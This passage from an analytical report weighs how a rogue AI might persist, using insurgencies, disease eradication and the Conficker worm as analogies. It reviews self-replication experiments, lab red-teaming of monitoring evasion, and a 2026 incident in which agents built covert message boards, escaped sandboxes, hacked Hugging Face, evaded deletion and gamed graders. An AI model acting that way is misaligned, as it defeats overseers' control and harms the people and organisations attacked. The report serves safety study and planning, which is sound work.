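The study also gives the number of insurgencies still running at two-year intervals, which allows rough estimates of hazard rates. About 6 per cent of ongoing insurgencies ended each year in the first ten years, about 11 per cent between the tenth and sixteenth years, and only about 2 per cent over the next eight years. The two-exit model would fit this pattern poorly because it assumes constant rates. The slow period may be partly luck, since only about twenty conflicts lasted long enough to enter it. It is also what one would expect if the insurgencies that were easier to end had ended first.

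Insurgents did not win just by surviving. Of the conflicts that one side won, governments won 11 of the 24 that ended within ten years, 10 of the 20 that ended in the next ten, and 7 of the 10 that lasted longer. RAND considers the relationship between duration and outcome weak, and the last group has only ten cases, but they count against the popular view that a guerrilla force wins as long as it doesn't lose. An AI that gained computing power while hiding would be in a better position than most ageing guerrilla movements.

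Governments tend to lose to insurgents more quickly than they defeat them. In June 1958 Cuba's president, Fulgencio Batista, sent an army of 30,000 to 40,000 men against about 300 full-time guerrillas, and by the end of the year his government had collapsed. When a government wins, the violence usually declines over several years. An insurgency that passes its turning point at around ten years typically fades out in its sixteenth year, and for some of that time neither side may realise that the war is over.

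Some insurgencies return after apparent defeat. Peru beat the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, in 1992, but it re-emerged ten years later. RAND blames Peru's failure to deal with the causes of the revolt. Sri Lanka's war with the Tamil Tigers was one of the 16 unfinished conflicts in 2006, more than twenty years after it began, but the army destroyed the Tigers in 2009. RAND expected at least one splinter group or set of hibernating cells to follow, but the Tigers did not go back to war in the next decade. A conflict can therefore seem endemic for a generation and still end in near elimination.

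Progress is hard to measure while the fighting lasts. After the Tet Offensive of 1968, defections from the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, rose from about 18,000 a year to more than 40,000. Many observers concluded that South Vietnam and the United States were gaining the advantage. But American support for the war was collapsing, and South Vietnam fell in 1975. A government fighting an AI could similarly misread a count of cleaned machines, because the count rises both when defenders work faster and when there are more infections to find.

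Insurgencies fit the contested state while rebels hold towns or provinces, and many of those that drop to low activity fit the endemic state. They differ most from an AI adversary in what they need to keep going. Insurgents need recruits, somewhere to train and rest, and usually foreign support. In RAND's sample, insurgents with a state sponsor won about two out of three decided conflicts, but only one in five if the sponsor withdrew completely. Without any sanctuary, they won about one in seven. These are correlations, and a sponsor may prefer to back a group already winning.

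An AI could also benefit from a sponsor, such as a government that let it use a data centre, but it would not need volunteers. A guerrilla movement that loses half its fighters may need years to replace them, whereas an AI with enough hardware could replace lost copies in hours. The Tigers could not replace their leader after he was killed, but any surviving copy of an AI might be able to take over from the others. Governments also rely on deserters and informers to learn what insurgents are doing, and there may be none among copies of a single model. The ten-year median is therefore a poor forecast for a war with an AI.

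### Korea since 1953

Stalemates in the strict sense are rarer than long wars. RAND follows Zartman in describing a stalemate as a situation in which neither side can escalate without unacceptable harm to itself, and adds that stalemates seldom occur in internal conflicts. The most familiar example is the Korean War, which was between two states that each claimed the whole of Korea.

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, was at first an extreme case of a contested state. Seoul changed hands four times in nine months. By the middle of 1951 the front had settled near the 38th parallel, where the war had started, and in July the two sides began to negotiate. They took two years to reach an agreement, mainly because they disagreed about whether prisoners should be sent home against their will. During the negotiations, soldiers kept dying in battles for hills along a front that hardly moved.

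The commanders of the United Nations forces, the North Korean army and the Chinese volunteers signed an armistice on 27 July 1953. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to fight on, and South Korea never signed. The armistice drew a line across the peninsula, required each side to withdraw two kilometres from it, and barred both sides from bringing in new kinds of weapons. It left the political dispute to a conference, which met in Geneva in 1954 and failed. By Kreutz's definitions the armistice is a ceasefire and not a peace agreement, and seventy years later no peace treaty had replaced it.

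Both sides have had good reasons not to restart the war. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and the North Korean government could hardly expect to survive a war with South Korea and the United States. In 1994 the United States considered bombing a North Korean nuclear reactor, but the likely casualties in a new war were a strong reason not to. Deadly attacks along the line have not restarted the war. North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in 1976 in a dispute over pruning a tree, and in 2010 North Korean artillery killed four people on a South Korean island.

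The Korean armistice's ban on new weapons lasted only four years. In 1957 the United Nations Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban, saying the North had already broken it, and American nuclear weapons arrived the next year. The United States withdrew them in 1991, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The armistice line has held throughout, probably because anyone can see when an army crosses it. Limits on growing stronger are harder to check and more tempting to break, and a truce with an AI would depend mostly on such limits.

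Korea fits the working definition of a stalemate well, but several things that stabilised it might be missing with an AI. Each side had territory to lose and a government that could order its soldiers to stop shooting. Scattered copies of an AI might have no such chain of command, so a truce with some of them might not bind the others. People can also live very differently under the same stalemate. South Korea became a rich democracy, while North Koreans have spent more than seventy years under a dictatorship that the armistice left in place.

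### What "eradicated" means

Public health specialists have had to decide what counts as getting rid of a disease. The usual definitions come from a workshop in Dahlem, Berlin, in 1997:

- **Control** reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level, and the work has to continue to keep it there.
- **Elimination** means no new cases in a particular region. The work still has to continue, because the disease can come back from elsewhere.
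- **Eradication** means no new cases anywhere, permanently, so the work can stop.
- **Extinction** means that the agent that causes the disease no longer exists, even in a laboratory.

Public health uses the word "elimination" differently. Eliminating an AI adversary includes eliminating any copies that could be revived, which is closest to what public health calls extinction. Even smallpox does not meet that standard, because laboratories still hold samples of the virus.

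Smallpox infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus was unusually vulnerable. It infected only humans, so it could not survive in other animals. Almost everyone who could pass it on had a recognisable rash, and survivors were usually immune for life. The vaccine was cheap, gave years of protection in one dose and kept well in hot climates. Health workers could therefore find an outbreak, vaccinate the people around it and be reasonably sure they had ended it.

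The smallpox virus still exists. In 1978 it killed a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who worked above a laboratory that held it. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep stocks. In 2014 scientists found six forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and the virus in at least two of them could still grow. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The equivalent for an AI would be a stored copy of its weights, or a published training recipe that lets someone make a similar model. Smallpox suggests that a society can recover completely while such copies and recipes still exist, as long as it guards the ones it knows about and can respond if something escapes.

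Malaria lacks nearly all the weaknesses that made smallpox eradicable. Mosquitoes carry it, many infected people have no symptoms, and one of the parasites that cause it can lie dormant in the liver for months or years and then cause illness again. People who recover gain only partial protection. The WHO ran a global eradication campaign from 1955 to 1969, based largely on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. The campaign cleared the disease from some countries, mostly richer or cooler ones, but elsewhere mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and parasites became resistant to the main drug, chloroquine. The WHO estimated about 263 million cases and nearly 600,000 deaths in 2023.

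Sri Lanka nearly eliminated malaria, with cases falling from about 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The government then stopped most spraying and reduced its surveillance, and by 1969 there were more than half a million cases a year. After decades of further effort, the country recorded its last locally acquired case in 2012 and received the WHO's malaria-free certificate in 2016.

Such relapses are common. In a 2012 review, Justin Cohen and colleagues identified 75 resurgences of malaria in 61 countries since the 1930s. They attributed 68 of these at least partly to the weakening of control programmes, most often for lack of money. This is the strongest historical evidence that an endemic AI could resurge if the budget for removing it is based on the previous year's losses.

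Malaria fits the endemic state wherever a government suppresses it but has not eliminated it. A surviving AI would probably resemble malaria more than smallpox, since a compromised server may look healthy, an inactive copy can remain in a backup, and fixing one flaw doesn't protect a machine against others. Unlike a pathogen, however, an AI could plan. Resistance to chloroquine took years to develop, as parasites that happened to tolerate the drug left more descendants. An AI could change its methods in an afternoon, and it could deliberately stay quiet until a government cut the budget for removing it. But defenders can wipe or destroy an infected machine, which gives them a large advantage over doctors.

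### Conficker, 2008 to 2026

Conficker is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows for which Microsoft had released a fix on 23 October 2008, about four weeks before the worm appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), based on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm, cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

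Each day, a machine infected with the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them for instructions from the worm's unknown author or authors. Defenders had to block all 250 names, because whoever controlled the worm needed to register only one to reach the infected machines. A small security company, Support Intelligence, began by buying names at its own expense. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, writes that this was soon recognised as "fundamentally unsustainable". In 2008 the security firm FireEye had used the same method against Srizbi, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and the criminals regained control of the network.

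Early in 2009 Microsoft, antivirus firms, academics and the organisations that run the domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group to share the work. The worm's authors responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than a hundred endings, most of them national. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to each other. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than a hundred countries to cooperate, and some national operators refused to block names without a court order. Mistakes in March let the worm's authors update nearly a million machines. In April they used some of these machines to sell fake antivirus software, and afterwards they seem to have abandoned the network.

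For those five months, Conficker was a small conflict over who controlled several million computers. Blocking the domains then contained the worm. Members of the group considered this their biggest success and not cleaning the machines their biggest failure, although some doubted that complete cleaning had ever been realistic.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the cleanup using records of infected machines trying to contact the blocked domains. Other counts come from the security company Trend Micro; Dark Reading's *Conficker*, a news report on Trend Micro's later figures; and Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*. These sources count different things, so the table does not form a single series.

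| Date | Count | What the number measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 | 5 to 13 million | Computers with the early versions | The Rendon Group |
| 2012 | 2.6 million | Detections by one company's software | Trend Micro |
| 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Computers still infected | Asghari and colleagues |
| Seven years on | Over 600,000 | Infected internet addresses | Cluley |
| 2015 | 290,000 | Detections by one company's software | Dark Reading |
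| 2016 | 300,000 | Detections by one company's software | Dark Reading |
| 2017, part of the year | 330,000 | Detections by one company's software | Dark Reading |

Asghari and colleagues found that infections peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. After that, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country. At that rate, a million infections would take about thirty years to fall to one. The decline may have slowed later, since Trend Micro's detections stopped falling between 2015 and 2017. But detections include attempted infections that the software blocked, so they are only a rough guide to how many machines were still infected.

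The researchers first tried to fit epidemic models to these data but abandoned them. Such models usually assume constant rates, which is unrealistic over six years, and for some countries several different combinations of rates fitted equally well. This is a reason for caution about the reinfection model of an endemic AI, because even six years of daily records were not enough to estimate reliably how fast the worm was spreading and how fast people were removing it.

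Copies remained partly because the fix closed only one of the worm's ways into a computer. Later versions also spread through USB drives and weak passwords. *Some conficker lessons learned* (de Beaupre, 2009) describes an outbreak at an academic campus where the vast majority of the infected machines had the fix and up-to-date antivirus software. Some people cleaned a computer and then reinfected it from the USB drive where they had saved their files.

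Another reason is that the people with infected machines were the hardest to reach. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than use of the old Windows versions the worm could infect, so owners of infected computers were replacing them more slowly than other people replaced theirs. Infections peaked much higher in countries with a lot of unlicensed software, partly because users of pirated copies often turn off automatic updates. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

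Containing Conficker may also have weakened the case for cleaning infected machines. Germany, Japan, Australia and several other countries had national centres to help people remove infections, but Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that these centres affected Conficker's growth, peak or decline. They suspect that some internet providers saw little reason to spend money cleaning up a botnet that nobody controlled any more. The infected machines were still a danger, because the weaknesses that had let Conficker in could let in other malware. About 15 per cent of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more serious threat at the time, also showed signs of Conficker, though shared addresses may exaggerate the overlap. The researchers were more encouraged by Finland, which had been notifying users and cleaning machines since 2005 and had kept its infection rates low for years.

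The last copies of Conficker may be in places where nobody looks. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), from a US national laboratory, examines an infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany in 2016, seven years after defenders had cut the worm off from its authors. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026), which the industrial security company Dragos updated in July 2026, is a guide to removing old infections from factories and utilities. It lists Conficker among the most common infections and makes finding offline and portable machines a separate step. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) explains that many industrial companies are only now getting tools that show what is on their networks, and that industrial systems are much harder to update than office computers.

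Conficker since 2009 fits the endemic state only loosely, because infections fell for years instead of settling at a steady level. It is still a worrying precedent, because copies survived for more than seventeen years even though a fix was free and, after 2009, nobody was improving the worm or resisting the cleanup. Worms do not learn, so Conficker adapted only when its authors changed it, and that stopped when they left. An AI adversary might make such changes itself for as long as any capable copy was running.

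Containment would also be harder. Cutting Conficker off from its creators left the infected machines without instructions, but a copy of an AI would keep its abilities and might not need instructions. However, Conficker was a small program that ran unnoticed on almost any Windows computer, while a powerful AI model needs far more memory and processing power. The old office and factory machines where Conficker survived could store pieces of such a model but could not run it at a useful speed. Defenders would therefore have fewer places to search for running copies, at least until ordinary computers became powerful enough to run them.

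## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems persisting

A misaligned AI would need more than Conficker did to become a persistent adversary. It would have to:

- get out of the environment its developers confine it to;
- copy itself to other machines;
- obtain computing power that its developers cannot switch off;
- survive a search by people who know it is there;
- keep pursuing an aim that conflicts with human control, for longer than a single task takes.

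AI systems have escaped containment several times, and in experiments they have copied themselves onto badly protected machines. The evidence for the other three conditions is weaker, and no known system has met all five.

News reports tend to use "rogue AI" for several kinds of activity. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems, as human hackers do, from breaking out of an environment meant to confine the AI. Both had happened by October 2026, when Sourbut was writing. Full escape was still hypothetical, as was infiltration by an AI acting as an insider. An AI can break out of one company and into another without escaping, because the computation behind its actions may still be running on its developer's machines. The developer can then stop it by switching those machines off, but only if somebody realises this is necessary.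 Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports a similar distinction by Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

### Copying onto another machine

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divided self-replication into obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers and persisting there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on each of 15 of the 20 task families. But RepliBench scored the tasks separately, whereas a real attempt has to complete all the steps in a row.

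Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave an agent one prompt telling it to break into a second computer and install a working model there, along with the software that lets a model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, and the table gives some of the results for a single jump between machines.

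| Model | Runs | Refusals | Success rate without refusals | Weights it copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 6% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 16% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 81% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 33% | Qwen's |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 19% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 33% | Its own |

The last column matters because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, so the Claude and GPT agents had no weights of their own to copy and installed a Qwen model instead. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 therefore shows that a strong model can break in and install a model, but not that it can copy itself. The Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and they did copy themselves. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate drops to 15 per cent and the larger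 Qwen model's to 7 per cent.

The team also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. For the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9 per cent at the second jump and 6 per cent at the third. In a separate demonstration, the team started the smaller Qwen model once, on a rented machine in Canada, and then left it alone. It reached machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy launching the next attack. The team then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

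In the contagion model, an outbreak grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy before defenders remove it. That would take about 17 attempts per copy at a 6 per cent success rate, and about three at 33 per cent. These figures assume that every attempt has the same odds, so they are too low if the AI uses up the easiest targets first. The success rates have been rising quickly. Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and both companies have released stronger models since.

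Real targets would be harder to break into than Palisade's, which each had one simple weakness and no further defences, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. The agents were also following instructions, so the experiment measured whether they could replicate, not whether they would choose to. On the second question, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under operational pressure. In another, from 2024, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Both results came from particular test conditions, so they are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

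In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this. Eliminating a published model would be harder, because defenders would also have to remove the copy on the website and those on the drives of everyone who had downloaded it. They might have to settle for containment. However, the published weights were not hostile by themselves. The copies became attackers because of the prompt, which each copy had to pass on to the next.

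### Finding something to run on

Palisade's target machines already had the hardware needed to run the models. Even the smaller Qwen model ran on a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. An escaped AI would have to steal time on such processors or pay for it.

In one possible case of misuse, reported in PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026), a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba received security alerts about traffic from its training servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining. An agent had also opened a connection to an outside computer. No prompt had asked for either, and the team first took it for an ordinary security incident. If the agent really was mining, it had found a way to make money from its developer's processors, though it was still running on them.

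Earning money honestly seems to have been harder. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 got $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. In four runs it made nothing. Later models may well do better, and an AI that can steal does not have to be good at business. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute imagines an AI arranging to run on a cloud provider's machines without the knowledge of whoever pays the bill. Its developer could then no longer switch it off. No confirmed case is known.

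### Hiding inside an AI company

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, looked at hiding more directly. In February and March 2026 it assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", an unauthorised operation in pursuit of their own goals. It concluded that the agents could start a small one at all four companies, but probably could not have kept it going against serious countermeasures.

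David Rein, one of the testers, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile Claude. According to 80,000 Hours, he found that an agent could start an unmonitored cloud job large enough to run about one copy of a leading model. Anthropic fixed problems as he found them. Taking the company's weights would have been harder, because at Anthropic and OpenAI two people had to approve access.

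The agents did much worse at sustaining a rogue deployment. To last for weeks, such a deployment has to spread to other machines and avoid leaving traces in logs and billing records. If someone investigates, those records have to be consistent with each other. METR's agents made obvious mistakes, and some of their attempts at concealment drew attention. Rein also wrote 16 good plans and 16 bad ones for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models could hardly tell the good plans from the bad. He estimated that if a misaligned model tried to do anything significant, Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

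Rein's estimate depends partly on agents being bad at finding blind spots in monitoring. A long operation gives a monitor many chances to catch an agent. If it has a one in twenty chance of catching each action, and those chances are independent, it will catch the agent about 95 per cent of the time within 60 actions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring caught 8 of them every time and 20 of them never. The 20 that were never caught suggest that the chances aren't independent, since an agent that found a blind spot could use it repeatedly.

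### The Hugging Face incident

A few months later, OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger test. OpenAI's technical report on it and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August 2026. The METR report is by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July.

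The agents were supposed to work alone and, in most cases, without internet access. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the package service | An internal OpenAI team noticed around this time |
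| 27 June | They probed OpenAI's internal network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Their traffic crashed the package service | OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials; rebuilding it wiped the message board |
| 8 July | They built a new message board and reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
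| 19–20 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of models mainly responsible |

METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. These agents were a minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They used the captured machines to access data and relay traffic. Neither account describes them moving a model onto those machines, and in Sourbut's terms they broke out and broke in but did not escape.

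This incident arguably fits the wording of the definition of a persistent AI adversary, for about two weeks. OpenAI responded on 5 July, and by 8 July agents were getting around its controls again. But OpenAI had treated the problem as a security fault in the package service, and the managers in charge of the response did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. The agents came back because OpenAI itself restarted the tests on 7 July, so they had not survived much of a search.

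OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Wiping the board removed the messages, but the new agents were still inclined to look for such a channel. I think this inclination best explains why a second board appeared within a day or so, in a different form.

Some of the tools survived as well. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require any earlier agent to be running. Defenders who stop every copy of an AI may therefore still have to find everything the copies left behind.

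The attack on Hugging Face had mostly ended before OpenAI knew about it. Many agents stopped early on 12 July because their runs ended, and METR does not know why two large batches ended then. The way the attack ended is therefore weak evidence that people could have stopped agents that were trying to stay active. OpenAI began its own clean-up on 20 July. In the first few hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages.

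OpenAI reported that it had shut down the model family by 23 July, then found one more little-used version and shut that down on 29 July. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding or doing any harm. OpenAI was searching its own computers for its own models, with nobody resisting, and still took more than a week to find the last one. It moved the weights into restricted storage rather than deleting them, so in the terms used here it contained the model without eliminating it.

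OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This would probably have helped in July, although staff had looked into an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

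### More than 100 notices

According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents also began posting lists of links on a dormant public German wiki for software developers on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet.

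This is the clearest public example of AI agents adapting to a removal effort during the effort itself. They adapted within hours or days, whereas Conficker needed its authors to write a new version. But the agents were protecting their notes, and a moderator on a small wiki is a weak adversary. Deleting every page would not have affected the models, which only their developer could have stopped. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026).

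Volunteers then searched for more agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Much of this lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers could usually read what the agents had posted but could not tell which company was running them, so they could not know whether anyone was still running them.

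By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that OpenAI also sends a notice when it cannot tell whether information was meant to be public, so a notice does not mean that agents hacked the organisation or saw private data. The review had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but it was not finished and OpenAI expected to send more notices. In one of the more serious cases, an agent got past access restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and the authorities heard about it in September.

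For the review, OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to search 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had those records because the agents ran on its own systems. If an AI had escaped to machines belonging to many owners, no single company would have the records to search.

OpenAI has published the most about its incidents, but other companies have had them too. Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026) mentions cyberattacks by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, and Willison (2026) notes that Google has confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies.

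None of these disclosures describes an AI that is still at large. How reassuring that is depends on how likely someone would be to notice one. Suppose there was a 2 per cent chance that a copy had escaped, and a search had an even chance of finding any escaped copy. Finding nothing would lower the chance of an escape only to about 1 per cent. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued in December that the companies had moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up with what AI systems can do.

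### What the agents were trying to do

The remaining condition is a lasting aim that conflicts with human control, and the summer's agents mostly had a very short-term aim. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Either way, the attack was pointless, because most of the agents already had the answer they needed and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it.

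Agents on other websites had equally mundane concerns. Fortune (2026) describes more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

Sceptics conclude that "rogue" is the wrong word. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack negligence. They are probably right about the causes, but the causes matter less to the people affected, who face an agent that resists removal even if it does so only to pass a test. The sceptics' account implies that the resistance should stop when the test ends, as it largely did in July.

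In August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models it was testing had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* names the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, and says they tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. Fortune adds that agents running on Mythos created fake profiles and wiped evidence of their actions. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents' attempts to tamper with their records seem to have targeted the automatic graders, and there is little sign that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

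The message board showed one way an aim could outlast the agents that started with it. The agent that set up the main board handed over to a successor, which gave assignments to hundreds of others. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent posted a message telling it to. Others refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

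So the group's projects did not depend on any one agent, though they depended on OpenAI continuing to run agents on impossible tasks. Many ordinary jobs have no natural end. An agent told to keep a service online or a business profitable would have a standing reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody had made it hostile to people. METR's investigators studied agents whose runs ended within days, so their findings provide little evidence about how long such an agent would keep trying.

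## Exercises and emergency plans for an AI that survives the first response

The agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped within days, so nobody has yet had to respond to an AI that kept going. The closest substitutes for that experience are written emergency plans and exercises in which officials and researchers act out a crisis. Most of these plans and exercises focus on the first days of an incident.

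### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In October 2025, RAND published the most detailed public account of such an exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months, with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns.

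In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players argued about this in every run because each answer called for a different response:

- If China had done it, the players saw an act of war, and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
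- Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- Against a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

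In the second turn, a week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. A week is a long time to spend on attribution, because in the contagion model an AI that spreads at a rate of 0.3 per day grows about eightfold in that time if nobody removes it and most machines are still clean.

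Players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run they pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to organise anything. In the two runs where players discussed what to tell the public, some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

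Many players thought that current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be "nearly impossible", because the agents had spread so far. The scenario's designers had decided the extent of that spread in advance, so the players were judging a very bad starting position, not how likely a real AI would be to reach it. Most of the players were also not practised in government crises. By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, 11 of them in the last run, and the other 33 were analysts.

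The players' requests may be more informative than their pessimism. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five "playbooks" that players wanted, including backup systems for finance and food, a back channel to Beijing, and plans for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure. None of the twelve covers how to tell whether the agents are gone or when to turn systems back on. The omission is understandable because the game ends a week after the attack, but players therefore never faced the decisions that a persistent adversary would make hardest.

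Other exercises have the same limitation. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that took senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France through a crisis that also had two turns. The attackers were human criminals using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT, so they could be arrested.

### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

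Players in a Washington exercise got further into the conflict. They used *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. According to one participant, the group included prominent AI thinkers and current or former government figures. The AI openly went rogue, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could have hoped for, and they responded by unplugging AI servers all over the world. This took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most of the players agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and expand again.

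At that point the AI had a few computers and humans had everything else. The players had largely contained a persistent adversary but not eliminated it. They counted this as defeat because they expected a superintelligence to win even from a position that weak. In the two-exit model, they were assuming that the chance of elimination was close to zero. They may have been right, but they did not test the assumption by playing out the rest of the conflict. An AI in that position would have trouble running many copies of itself or training a successor, and anyone who helped it get more hardware might expose it.

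The participant also thought the shutdown had hurt the players' chances, because it switched off the AI systems that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. A universal shutdown deprives the defenders of useful systems if those systems are trustworthy, but leaving them on could give the adversary allies if they are not.

Results also vary greatly with the setup. A player in two other AI Futures exercises reported that humans won easily when a competent and worried US government led an international pause in AI development, but the AIs won easily when China's government was the competent and worried one. These outcomes can't both be forecasts of how a conflict with an AI would go, but they suggest that players thought it mattered which government took the lead.

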